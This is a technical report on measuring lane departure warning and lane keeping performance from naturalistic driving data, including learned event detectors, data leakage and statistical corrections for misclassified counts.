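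Nodine and colleagues found that the rate of "lane busts", their term for departures, fell by 21% in the later test. The Department of Transportation's summary gives a 48% fall for the same fleet. The most likely explanation is that the two sources define departures differently, which matters more here than any plausible sampling error.

In a heavy-truck test, drivers received 13 lane departure warnings per 100 miles (8.1 per 100 km), of which 1.6 were invalid, according to Transport Topics' *Integrated Safety Systems Get High Marks From Drivers Who Participated in Testing*. That is 12%, close to the 14% for cars, though the two figures may be based on different definitions. The large European trial euroFOT used production vehicles, whereas both Michigan car tests used prototype systems.

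### Half a million departures in Ann Arbor

Much larger collections of departures exist. In *Evaluation of A Semi-Autonomous Lane Departure Correction System Using Naturalistic Driving Data*, Zhao, Wang and LeBlanc (2017) extracted 529,096 lane departures by 118 drivers from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan. That is almost 4,500 per driver, or about three a day if each driver took part for the full four years the data cover. Presumably, nearly all of them were harmless.

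The total is hard to interpret. The paper gives only two criteria for selecting events: each had to last between 0.5 and 10 s, and the car's average speed had to exceed 5 m/s (18 km/h). It does not mention excluding signalled lane changes, cut corners or manoeuvres at junctions. It also doesn't give the distance these drivers covered, so departures per 100 km can't be calculated. The project as a whole logged 34.9 million miles, but that covers 2,842 vehicles, and the researchers used only 98 cars. Dividing by the project's total distance would make departures look far too rare.

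Zhao and colleagues wanted the events for a simulation. They approximated each departure as a curve that leaves the lane and returns:

y = d_y − (4d_y / d_x²) × (x − d_x/2)²

Here x is the distance travelled since the crossing, y is how far the car is over the line, d_y is the maximum of y, and d_x is the value of x when the car returns to the line. For example, a car that is over the line for 2 s at 25 m/s travels 50 m before it returns. If it goes at most 0.3 m over, it reaches that point after 25 m.

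They then fitted a statistical model to eight variables, including duration, speed and road curvature, and used it to generate 200 artificial departures on each side. A simulated steering correction began once the car was 0.2 m over. It reduced the area between the car's path and the lane centre by 26% on the left and 34% on the right.

This is a cheap way to compare designs before building a prototype. But if the original events include deliberate manoeuvres, the artificial ones will too. The data could also supply realistic drifts for testing when a warning would sound, though simulating the warning's benefit would need a separate model of how drivers respond.

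### Evidence from recent production cars

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines where lane keeping assist fails on the road. It uses more than 200 hours of driving in Florida, starting in the summer of 2024, and over 80 hours contributed by users of Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The data cover more than 60 car models. Many of the examples involve lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane, rather than systems that make a single correction near the edge.

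A distance of more than 0.25 m from the lane centre counted as a significant deviation, and a distance of more than 0.65 m, or any disengagement of the system, counted as a critical failure. Neither is necessarily a lane departure. When a 1.8 m wide car is 0.65 m off centre in a 3.6 m lane, its nearer side is still 0.25 m inside the lane line.

The failures happened most often with faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, or sharp curves. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a truck passed. On a sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide, which would put the example car 0.3 m over the line. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limits on how hard or fast the system may turn the wheel.

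They also fitted a straight line to the relationship between curvature κ and position:

deviation in metres = −8.327κ + 0.214

The fit supports a general tendency to run wide, but the effect is small. On a bend with a radius of 167 m (a curvature of 0.006 per metre), the curvature term is only 5 cm. The formula can't account for the Ioniq's 1.2 m, so an average trend predicts the worst failures poorly.

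Wang and colleagues use curvature, speed, road type, markings, lighting, weather and surface quality to predict whether the assist will work normally, deviate or disengage. Their model uses random forests and XGBoost, two standard machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees, and they report high accuracy and recall. In the model, the risk of deviation rises markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre, and reliability declines above 60.7 mph (98 km/h).

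The model could help a road authority decide which roads to inspect first. It is less suitable for predicting how often a car will fail, because the researchers collected about equal amounts of normal and failed driving. If failures made up 1% of real driving but half of the training data, a stretch of road that the model rates at 50% would have a true failure rate of about 1%. The paper also doesn't describe testing the model on roads or car models left out of training.

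A more basic problem is that the reference for the car's lane position came from Openpilot's own camera-based model. Wang and colleagues consider it more robust than the systems built into the cars, but faded paint and glare can cause errors in any camera-based system. If Openpilot misplaces a faint line, the data may show a deviation that never happened, and these errors will be most common in the same conditions that Wang and colleagues blame for failures.

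Only some of these findings carry over to lane departure warnings:

| Problem | Effect on lane keeping assist | Effect on lane departure warning |
|---|---|---|
| Faded, wet or low-contrast markings | Car wanders or assist disengages | No warning, or a warning about the wrong line |
| Lines that split or end at a merge | Car may follow the wrong line | Possible warning although the driver is on course |
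| Limited steering force on a sharp curve | Car runs wide | None, because the driver is steering |

Camera problems in lane centring also apply to lane departure warning, because both functions have to find the lane, but the failure rates do not carry over. When lane centring loses a line, the car may soon wander, which makes the failure visible. When a warning system loses the same line, it gives no warning, and nobody notices unless the driver happens to drift at that moment. Curves can still cause trouble for a warning system, since it must judge the car's path relative to a bending line, but steering limits do not affect it.

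### Making the comparison defensible

A comparison needs a measure of lateral position that doesn't depend on the camera under test. If the same camera supplies both the warnings and the departures, a line it doesn't detect produces neither, so the comparison omits the most important failure. LeBlanc and colleagues' lane-keeping analysis has this limitation because it used only periods when the warning system had found both boundaries with at least 90% confidence. That was reasonable for measuring how well people steer, but the analysis can't show what happened where the markings were poor.

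Barickman and colleagues added cameras pointing down at the road on both sides of the car and a satellite receiver for accurate position. Szabo and Norcross (2006) describe another design for this purpose in *An Independent Measurement System for Performance Evaluation of Road Departure Crash Warning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Where the paint has worn away completely, downward-facing cameras cannot detect the lane markings either, but accurate satellite positioning and a surveyed map of the lane edges can be used to locate the car within the lane.

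The analyst should define a departure before looking at the results. The definition should specify which edge of the marking counts, how far and for how long the tyre must cross it, the minimum speed, and how to treat lane changes, junctions and cut corners. Strict rules make the events cleaner but discard data. LeBlanc and colleagues' filter for steady lane keeping left 183 of almost 2,500 hours, and it removed any period with braking, even though some drivers brake when they realise they are in trouble.

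Evaluators must next decide how close in time a warning and a departure must be to count as a pair. Nodine and colleagues matched alerts with dangerous driving situations using a window from 10 s before the alert to 15 s after it. A window that wide creates some matches by chance. At 100 km/h and 8 warnings per 100 km, an unrelated warning would fall within a given 25 s about 5% of the time. On a winding road with a warning every minute on average, this would happen 34% of the time.

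A short window has the opposite fault, because it can exclude valid warnings of slow drifts. A car drifting at 0.1 m/s takes 7.5 s to cover the 0.75 m that ISO allows between the earliest warning and the boundary, whereas a car drifting at 0.5 m/s takes 1.5 s. It is safer to follow each drift from its beginning and accept a warning only if it starts before the tyre reaches the latest permitted position. Each warning should count for only one departure. Otherwise, the same warning could be counted for a second crossing a few seconds later, while the system was suppressing further warnings.

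Analysts can then review video to check what the signals can't show. *Methodology for Extraction of Data Elements from the UMTRI Naturalistic Driving Study* describes a second analysis of recordings from 44 drivers in the 2006 trial. The analysts used the system's alerts only as a starting point and wrote a new definition of a departure. From the video, they graded the lane markings on a five-point scale from highly visible to nonexistent and recorded whether the road was wet or snowy. They also found that the data incorrectly listed the shoulder width as 5 m everywhere and that the recorded curve radii were inaccurate. Some stretches of driving appeared more than once, which would have inflated the totals if the duplicates had been counted.

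Reviewing a sample is usually enough. If reviewers check 200 randomly chosen warnings and find 86% valid, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few drivers produced most of the warnings. Reviewers should judge whether the car left its lane, and whether the driver meant it to, before they learn whether the car gave a warning.

Reviewing only the warnings cannot reveal departures that triggered no warning. The sample must also include moments when the independent sensor measured the tyre near or over the edge but the car gave no warning, plus some randomly chosen driving in which neither system detected anything. Most of this random driving will be uneventful, since the cars spent only 36 minutes over the line in the 183 hours of steady lane keeping.

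## Detecting departures and driver intent from vehicle-bus signals

Reviewers can check a few hundred events from one trial, but the largest collections of ordinary driving contain millions. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of more than 36 million miles of driving by more than 3,800 participants. Their software found about 3 million lane changes and 300,000 departures from the lane or road. Watching 30 s of video for each event would take one person 27,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

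A learned event detector could find departures where the record of lateral position is missing or poor, and it could distinguish unintended drifts from deliberate lane changes.

Separating departures from lane changes is hard partly because there are ten lane changes for every departure. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of 300,000 departures and mistakes 5% of 3 million lane changes for departures. It would report 285,000 real departures and 150,000 lane changes, so about a third of its reports would be wrong.

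The angle at which a car crosses the line helps to distinguish departures from lane changes. Ali and colleagues found that departures cluster between 0 and 2°, while lane changes typically have larger angles that shrink as speed rises. On fast roads, the angles can be similar. Lin and Bao, in *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, studied 31,211 overtaking lane changes in Michigan and found that the highest lateral speed averaged 1.0 to 1.2 m/s. At 108 km/h, a lateral speed of 1.1 m/s corresponds to an angle of only 2.1°.

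### What the signals can and can't show

| Bus signal | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Distance travelled each second | Direction |
| Steering angle | How far the wheel is turned | Whether the car is following the road or leaving the lane |
| Yaw rate | How fast the car is turning | How fast the road is turning |
| Lateral acceleration | Roughly, speed times yaw rate | Position, and the effect of a sloping road surface |
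| Indicator | A manoeuvre the driver has announced | Unannounced manoeuvres |

None of these signals shows where the line is. Software can estimate sideways movement by adding up the yaw rate to get a heading, then combining the heading with speed. But a small constant error in yaw rate grows quickly:

position error ≈ ½ × speed × yaw-rate error × time²

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a yaw-rate error of 0.1° per second produces a position error of 0.09 m after 2 s, 0.55 m after 5 s and 2.2 m after 10 s. Bus signals therefore can't replace the lane data for a whole drive, but they can bridge a short gap in it if the position and heading were accurate when the gap began and the shape of the road is known.

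Suppose a driver falls asleep as the road enters a gentle bend with a radius of 2,000 m, and the car continues straight ahead. If it started 0.9 m from the line, it reaches the line after 60 m, or 2.4 s. Its speed, steering angle and yaw rate are the same as those of a car staying in its lane on a straight road, so no classifier can tell the two apart from those signals alone, however much data it learns from.

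*Indirect Road Departure Mitigation System for Passenger Vehicle* (Iqbal and Adsul, 2026) proposes detecting road departures without a camera. A decision tree uses speed, steering angle, yaw rate and lateral acceleration to detect a departure, and the system then warns the driver and steers. The abstract reports validation in simulation and in a vehicle but gives no error rates. The method might recognise an abrupt swerve, but a slow drift barely changes these signals. It also runs inside the car rather than as an offline detector.

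### Recognising a manoeuvre

Bus signals are more useful for recognising what kind of manoeuvre took place. Alonso-Fernandez, Butt and Tiwari (2025), in *Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals*, recorded ten signals from five Volvo trucks during ordinary work in Europe. These included speed, acceleration, accelerator position, indicators, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. They used video to label 865 recordings as overtakes and 382 as other situations, such as left turns or making room for merging traffic. The classifiers used only the bus signals.

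The researchers compared a small neural network, a random forest and two support vector machines, which look for a boundary that separates two classes of data. They trained each classifier on three trucks, then tested it on other recordings from those trucks and on the two remaining trucks:

| Classifier | Overtakes recognised: same trucks | Overtakes recognised: new trucks | Other situations rejected: same trucks | Other situations rejected: new trucks |
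|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.3% | 87.0% | 83.2% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 90.9% | 85.2% | 84.5% | 38.5% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 85.2% | 81.7% | 78.9% | 70.5% |

Overtakes looked similar in every truck. The driver closed in on the vehicle ahead, often with the accelerator more than 90% down, and then steered left. Other situations varied much more, and the two new trucks had probably driven in heavier traffic. When the training data included all five trucks, the random forest correctly rejected 95.8% of the other situations in the two new trucks but recognised only 82.5% of their overtakes. The rejection rates fit 56 out of 78 recordings (about 72%) before retraining and 23 out of 24 afterwards. With only 24 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the 95.8% runs from about 79% to almost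 100%.

The trucks' data logger saved a recording only when several conditions held, including that the truck's lane-change status signal was active. Overtakes that did not activate this signal never entered the dataset. A recognition rate of 90% therefore applies only to overtakes that activated the signal, and the study can't show how many others there were.

Recognising lane changes from motion alone seems harder. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Das and others that reached 75 to 76% accuracy using speed, yaw rate and two acceleration signals from American road data. Two-thirds of the examples contained no lane change, so always predicting "no lane change" would have been 67% accurate. A 2017 simulator study reached 90 to 97%, but simulated driving lacks much of the variety of real roads.

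Much recent work, such as *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), starts from vehicle trajectories, in which position is already known. Even with positions, a classifier may not transfer to another country. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) used motorway data from Germany and Hong Kong. Accuracy was 85.4% when training and test data came from the same dataset and 71.9% when they came from different ones. Training on both raised it to 86.8%.

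### Finding the events in a continuous recording

Researchers usually measure classification accuracy on recordings already divided into events. *Driver Maneuver Detection and Analysis Using Time Series Segmentation and Classification* reports accuracy for both extracting events and classifying them. Four classifiers reached 97.7 to 99.0% accuracy on events that were already separated. Extracting events from continuous data was only 59.3% accurate for left lane changes and 85.6% for lane keeping, and a classifier can't recover events lost at that step.

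For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of human driving in 115 vehicle models and used simple rules on lane and steering signals to find possible lane changes. Annotators watched 36,488 candidates on video, and only 61.2% were real lane changes. For the five other types of event, such as braking and turning at junctions, between 94.8 and 99.6% of the sampled detections were correct.

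On several Ford models, faulty lane tracking made the signals show sideways drift that had not happened. A detector trained on those signals without video checks could learn to classify such errors as departures. The dataset includes the 14,152 rejected candidates, which could help train a better detector. But the annotators watched only the candidates that the rules had found, so their review measures precision but not recall.

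### Did the driver mean to leave the lane?

Many drivers signal late or not at all, which limits the indicator's use as a label for intent. *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers around Gothenburg. Drivers signalled before starting to move across in 59.9% of cases, only after starting in 32.9%, and never in 7.2%. In Lin and Bao's Michigan data, 29% of lane changes had no signal and another 35% had a late one.

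If an analyst labelled every unsignalled crossing as unintended, 3 million lane changes would produce 216,000 false drifts at the Swedish rate and about 870,000 at the Michigan rate, compared with the 300,000 departures that Ali and colleagues found. A detector trained on such labels would mostly learn to detect lane changes made without indicating.

The error also depends on the situation. NHTSA studied 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes and found that drivers signalled in 85% of planned changes to the left but only 24% of unplanned ones. Under this label, a swerve to avoid a collision will therefore often count as a drift.

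A detector that runs after the drive has better evidence than a live warning system because it can examine what happened next. *Mind2Drive* (2026) points out that predictions from vehicle motion remain closely tied to when the movement begins. This seriously limits a live system but not an offline detector, which can check whether the car settled in the next lane and leave cases where it returned to its original lane for someone to judge from the video.

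Earlier studies mostly tried to predict unintended departures for use in the car. Albousefi, Ying and colleagues (2014), in *A support vector machine approach to unintentional vehicle lane departure prediction*, used a Ford driving simulator. Sixteen drowsy people drove for three hours each, and six others drove for 20 minutes. The drowsy drivers left the lane unintentionally 3,508 times. The researchers trained the classifier on half of the departures and tested it on the rest, so the same drivers appeared in both halves.

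When predicting departures 0.2 s ahead, the classifier missed 4 of the drowsy drivers' 1,758 test departures and gave 2 false alarms. At 0.4 s, it had 10 misses and 137 false alarms. These scores are impressive, but a car drifting at 0.5 m/s is only 10 cm from the line 0.2 s before it crosses. The most useful inputs in these data were lateral position and lateral speed. A simulator provides both exactly, but a detector for road recordings is most needed when the recordings lack them.

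Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems*, tried to reduce unnecessary warnings by learning how each driver normally corrects a drift. They used recordings of ten drivers in Ann Arbor. The model takes speed, heading, turning rate, road curvature and lateral position, and predicts the car's path in steps of 0.1 s. In the main comparison, it warns only if all three of these conditions hold:

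- The time to line crossing is below 1 s.
- The predicted path goes more than 5 cm over the line.
- At the end of the prediction, the car is still over the line or less than 10 cm inside it.

Compared with the time condition alone, this cut the share of data points that triggered a warning from 27 to 14%. The abstract gives a false warning rate of 3.07%, but for one driver the rate ranged from 1.13 to 74.51%, depending on how far ahead the model predicted. The basic method's rate reached 492%, which is impossible under the paper's definition (false warnings divided by all warnings), so the percentages are hard to interpret.

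The results do not include the number of dangerous departures the quieter system missed. A driver who usually recovers may not do so if they fall asleep. The researchers deleted events in which an indicator was on or the car moved to the centre of the next lane, so the model never had to distinguish drifts from lane changes. They trained and tested it on the same ten people, on almost straight roads.

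*Predicting Driver Lane Change Maneuvers Using Vehicle Kinematic Data*, by Chen, Gabler and Sherony, describes an algorithm for detecting drifts out of the lane. The paper uses data from the 100-Car study of everyday driving around Washington, D.C. After finding a line crossing, the algorithm uses up to a minute of earlier driving to model the driver's usual combinations of lateral speed and distance to the line. It then searches the last 5 s before the crossing for the first point outside the range that covers 95% of those combinations.

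The team checked the algorithm against video of 949 lane changes and then ran it on 53,615. They did not check it on drifts, so the study doesn't establish that the algorithm can recognise them. The algorithm also tended to place the start of a lane change too late. In the video, drivers typically began steering 1.8 s before the crossing, but the algorithm typically put the start at 0.9 s before. The paper gives an average error of 2%, but its average delay of 0.7 s implies an average error of at least 14%, because every lead time was under 5 s.

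### When the labels come from the same camera

Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts from a line crossing, so it needs a lane tracker to find the line first. Many labels also depend on lane tracking. *A Naturalistic Driving Study for Lane Change Detection and Personalization* describes finding lane changes from a lane tracker's marking probabilities, then checking them against the car's motion. The check can remove false events, but it can't add those the tracker missed. The half a million Ann Arbor departures also rely on a camera for lane position, according to *Evaluation of Lane Departure Correction Systems Using a Stochastic Driver Model* (2017), and so does the personalised driver model.

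If that camera also triggers the warnings, a line it misses produces no label either, the same problem as in the road comparisons. Suppose a car leaves its lane unintentionally 100 times and its camera loses the line in 20 of those cases. The car warns in 76 of the other 80. An independent detector finds 78 of those 80 departures and 12 of the 20 that the camera missed, with no false detections:

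| Measure | Using the camera's labels | Using what really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 80 | 100 |
| Share with a warning | 95% | 76% |
| Detector's recall | 97.5% | 90% |
| Detector's precision | 87% | 100% |

Scoring against the camera's labels greatly overstates the warning system's performance. It also marks the detector's 12 most valuable detections as errors, so training on these labels would lead the detector to miss such departures.

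A second camera of a similar type may not solve this, since both can fail on the faded markings that Wang and colleagues linked to lane keeping failures. Human review of video is more independent, though people may not see a worn-away line either. The downward-facing cameras and surveyed lane maps described earlier provide a better reference for position.

Simulators provide exact positions and more information about the driver's condition. *An Investigation of Drowsy Lane Departures from Driving Simulator Studies* combines six studies with 380 drivers, far more than Albousefi and colleagues had. Such data could help train a detector to recognize drowsy drifting, but the detector would still need testing on real roads.

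### Sorting events and counting missed warnings

The evidence supports using learned detectors to sort events for human review. In the example of 3.3 million events, watching the 435,000 on the detector's list would take about 3,600 hours, compared with 27,500 hours for all of them. Reviewers could remove the 150,000 lane changes listed by mistake, but they would miss the 15,000 departures left off the list unless they also sampled the rejected events.

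A detector alone is not enough to count missed warnings, because it can mistake intended lane changes for drifts. Suppose there are 1,000 unintended departures, 50 of them without a warning, and 10,000 lane changes for which the car correctly gives no warning because the driver has signalled. The true share of unintended departures without a warning is 5%. A detector that finds 90% of both warned and unwarned departures, and mistakes 1% of the lane changes for drifts, would count 145 unwarned cases among 1,000 detections. The apparent share would be 14.5%, almost three times the true one.

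The error can also go the other way. Worn markings can prevent a warning and degrade the lateral position data, so a detector may miss unwarned departures more often than warned ones. If it found 890 of the 950 warned departures but only 10 of the 50 unwarned ones, and made no false detections, the apparent share of unwarned departures would be 1.1% instead of 5%, even though overall recall would be 90%. Correcting either count requires separate error rates for warned and unwarned departures, measured against a reference that doesn't depend on the car's camera.

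## Checking a learned detector before relying on it

A laboratory has to know a detector's error rates before it can trust or correct the detector's counts. It needs to take the most care in measuring errors that can hide a fault in the car, because the others only waste time.

### Which error hides a fault

When a detector is used to check whether a car warned its driver, a false detection is the dangerous error because it can hide a missing warning, while a missed detection only adds a few minutes of review.

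A car drifts over the line in 2,000 runs and gives no warning in 100 of them. People review every run in which the detector finds nothing. The laboratory can choose between two confidence thresholds:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real warnings missed | 3% | 1% |
| Share of runs without a warning that get a false detection | 1% | 5% |
| Needless reviews | 57 | 19 |
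| Failures hidden | 1 | 5 |
| Detector errors in total | 58 | 24 |

The lenient threshold results in less than half as many errors but leaves five times as many failures undetected, so choosing the threshold with the best overall accuracy would be a mistake here.

When the detector looks for departures rather than warnings, missing an event becomes the more serious error. The car may have given no warning for a missed departure, while a false detection only leads to a review. A laboratory that uses learned detectors for both warnings and departures should set a strict threshold for warnings and a lenient one for departures.

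Precision is a poor guide to hidden failures because it depends on how common warnings are. The relevant figure is specificity, the share of runs without a warning in which the detector correctly finds none. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the link between the two, with recall under its medical name, sensitivity:

precision = sensitivity × true rate / [sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)]

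A detector with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.99 has a precision of 99.9% on a track where 95% of runs contain a warning. On a road where 1% of the stretches examined contain one, the same sensitivity and specificity give a precision of 49%.

### Hold out whole vehicles

A random split usually puts runs of the same car in both the training and the test data. The detector can then score well by matching features peculiar to that car. This is a form of data leakage, in which information that will not be available in real use raises the test score.

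Engineers in the car industry have made this mistake. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one company. One had pooled images from different vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Another became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which there was little data. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams caught it in pilot work, well before production.

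The best evidence on how much leakage can matter comes from vibration recordings of machine bearings, which resemble steering-wheel recordings more closely than images do. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise worn bearings. They measured the chance that it ranked a faulty recording above a healthy one, which is 50% for guessing. On repeat recordings of bearings in the training data, the network scored 99 to 100%. When those bearings ran under a new load or speed, it scored 87 to 92%. On bearings absent from the training data, it scored 54 to 77%, depending on how they prepared the signal.

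Vieira and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so the gap can't be due to a smaller or less varied training set. Leakage also hid which of the three ways of preparing the signal was best, because all three looked almost perfect on repeat recordings, while one was clearly ahead on new bearings. They also examined 18 bearing studies from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one didn't explain its split. Most reported scores above 98%.

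The effect is sometimes smaller. In a second set of bearings, scores rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points when the test included other recordings of the training bearings. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a gain of about one point when a model that predicts clicks on adverts had seen the same adverts in training. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for steering signals, but a laboratory can do so by scoring its detector with and without this overlap between training and test data. The truck overtaking study described earlier gives some reason for concern, since all its classifiers were worse at rejecting other manoeuvres in trucks they had not been trained on.

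A random split is still the right test for some purposes. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict how small drones move, argues that the held-out data should resemble whatever the model will have to predict. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) similarly recommends holding out devices "according to the deployment claim". For a warning detector, that gives:

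| Held out of training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random runs | Use on further runs of the same cars with the same equipment |
| Whole car models | Use on a car model that is new to the laboratory |
| Whole sensor set-ups | Use with a different torque sensor or steering robot |
| Later software versions | Use on the same car after an update |

When a laboratory splits its data into training and test sets, it should count two car models that share a steering wheel and vibration motor as one. Any setting it chooses by looking at the data, such as the magnitude limits of an image filter, must be based only on the training cars.

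A laboratory with recordings of only eight car models can train the detector eight times, each time leaving out a different model and testing the detector on it. It should publish all eight results, because an average can hide a bad case. When Vieira and colleagues set their thresholds to find 90% of faults, the false alarm rate was about 7% for one type of fault and 46% for another.

### How many runs without a warning

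To measure specificity, the laboratory needs runs in which the car definitely gave no warning. It can get these by switching the warning off and repeating the same drifts. Some of the runs should cross raised markers and rough patches, since these are the most likely causes of a false detection.

Suppose the detector makes no false detections in n such runs. If its true false detection rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

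p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, so the result supports a rate just below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember. For 91 runs, this shortcut gives 3.3%, compared with the exact figure of 3.2%.

The same calculation applies to missed warnings. Medghalchi and Vogel held back roughly 91 warnings for testing, so even if the detector had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been around 3%.

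A single false detection raises the number of runs needed to support a rate below 1% to 473. The laboratory should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

Runs of the same car are not fully independent. If its steering column happens to produce a misleading vibration, the detector may fail on that car again and again, and 300 runs of a different car would never reveal it. A standard adjustment estimates how many independent runs a grouped sample is worth:

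effective runs = runs / [1 + (runs per car − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how alike the detector's errors are within one car. If it is 0.1, an illustrative value, 30 runs of each of 10 cars are equivalent to 300 / 3.9 = 77 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. Three runs of each of 100 cars would be equivalent to 250 independent runs, with a bound of 1.2%. Cutting recordings into segments doesn't make the data more independent. One of Vieira and colleagues' test sets had up to 240 segments, but they came from 24 recordings and many were nearly alike.

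The laboratory can allow for grouping by repeatedly drawing whole cars at random from the sample and recalculating the error rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, did this with whole papers. The method is useless when the sample contains no errors, because every redrawn sample will also contain none and the interval will have zero width.

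### Correcting a count for known errors

Once a laboratory knows the error rates, it can correct a total even though it doesn't know which detections are wrong. The usual formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease testing. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results, real events that the test finds and false detections:

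observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an analyst cuts road recordings into 10,000 stretches of equal length, and the detector marks a warning in 400 of them, or 4%. If its sensitivity is 0.97 and its specificity is 0.99, the true rate is (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.96, or 3.1%, so about 312 stretches contained a warning. The detector marked 303 of these, plus 97 stretches that contained no warning.

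The detector's error rates are also estimates. If sensitivity was measured on 100 stretches with a warning and specificity on 300 without one, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.9 to 4.3%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Recording ten times as much driving would barely narrow the interval, but checking the detector on 3,000 stretches without a warning instead of 300 would more than halve its width. These intervals use a normal approximation, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports performs poorly.

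Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

The method fails when events are rarer than false detections. If the detector marks 0.8% of stretches and the specificity is still 0.99, the formula gives (0.008 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.96, or −0.2%. A negative rate means the error rates don't fit the data, or chance has pushed the observed rate below the expected number of false detections. The study of AI reviewers sets such results to zero, which a safety engineer could misread as evidence that the event never happens.

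Positive results can be just as misleading. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the specificity on real roads is 0.985, slightly worse than the 0.99 measured on the track. The detector will mark 1.6% of stretches, and the formula, which still uses 0.99, will reduce this only to 0.6%, six times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains, for harmful online posts, that missed events lower a count by a fixed proportion, whereas the relative error from false detections grows as the events become rarer.

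Correcting one car's results with the detector's error rates from another car can reverse a comparison. For example, car A warns in 95% of drifts and car B in 98%. The detector's sensitivity is 0.97 for A but only 0.85 for B, because B's warning vibration is weaker. Its specificity is 0.99 for both. The detector therefore marks a warning in 83% of B's drifts. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives 86%, well below A's 95%, even though B warns more often.

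Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when one language model graded the answers of two others. The remedy is to measure sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 separately for each system compared. This quantity is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so when it is small, any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect. It is 0.96 for car A and 0.84 for car B, and a laboratory that had measured both would not have used A's figures for B.

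### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Reviewing a random sample of the very recordings under study avoids borrowed error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such a sample with a much larger number of machine labels. For a rate, the calculation is:

estimate = detector's rate in the unreviewed recordings − (detector's rate − human rate, both in the reviewed sample)

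The second part measures the error in the detector's count and subtracts it from the total. Suppose the detector marks 4% of 10,000 unreviewed stretches. People review another 1,000, chosen at random, and find warnings in 31. The detector marked 30 of these and 10 stretches that had no warning. It therefore marked 40 stretches instead of 31, which is 0.9 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is that 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1% of the unreviewed stretches contain a warning.

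The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the detector's errors / reviewed stretches + variance of its labels / unreviewed stretches)

Here the margin of error is 0.75 percentage points. The human sample alone would also have given an estimate of 3.1%, but with a margin of 1.07 points. To get the narrower margin without the detector, people would have had to review about 2,000 stretches instead of 1,000.

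Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. If the detector does worse in rain, a random sample will include rain in roughly the right proportion. Several assumptions remain:

- The reviewed stretches must be a random sample of the same driving. A reviewer who picks the clearest recordings, or only those from one car, will get the wrong correction.
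- The detector must not have learned from the reviewed stretches, or its errors there will be unusually few.
- The human labels must be right. If a worn-out vibration motor leaves no trace that a reviewer can find, the method treats the reviewer's mistake as the truth.
- The simple interval assumes independent stretches, so an analyst with many stretches from each car or driver needs a wider one.

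If the detector is very inaccurate, the interval can be wider than the one from the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving poor machine labels less weight. If the same small set of human labels must also train the detector, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a method that makes better use of them than setting some aside for training.

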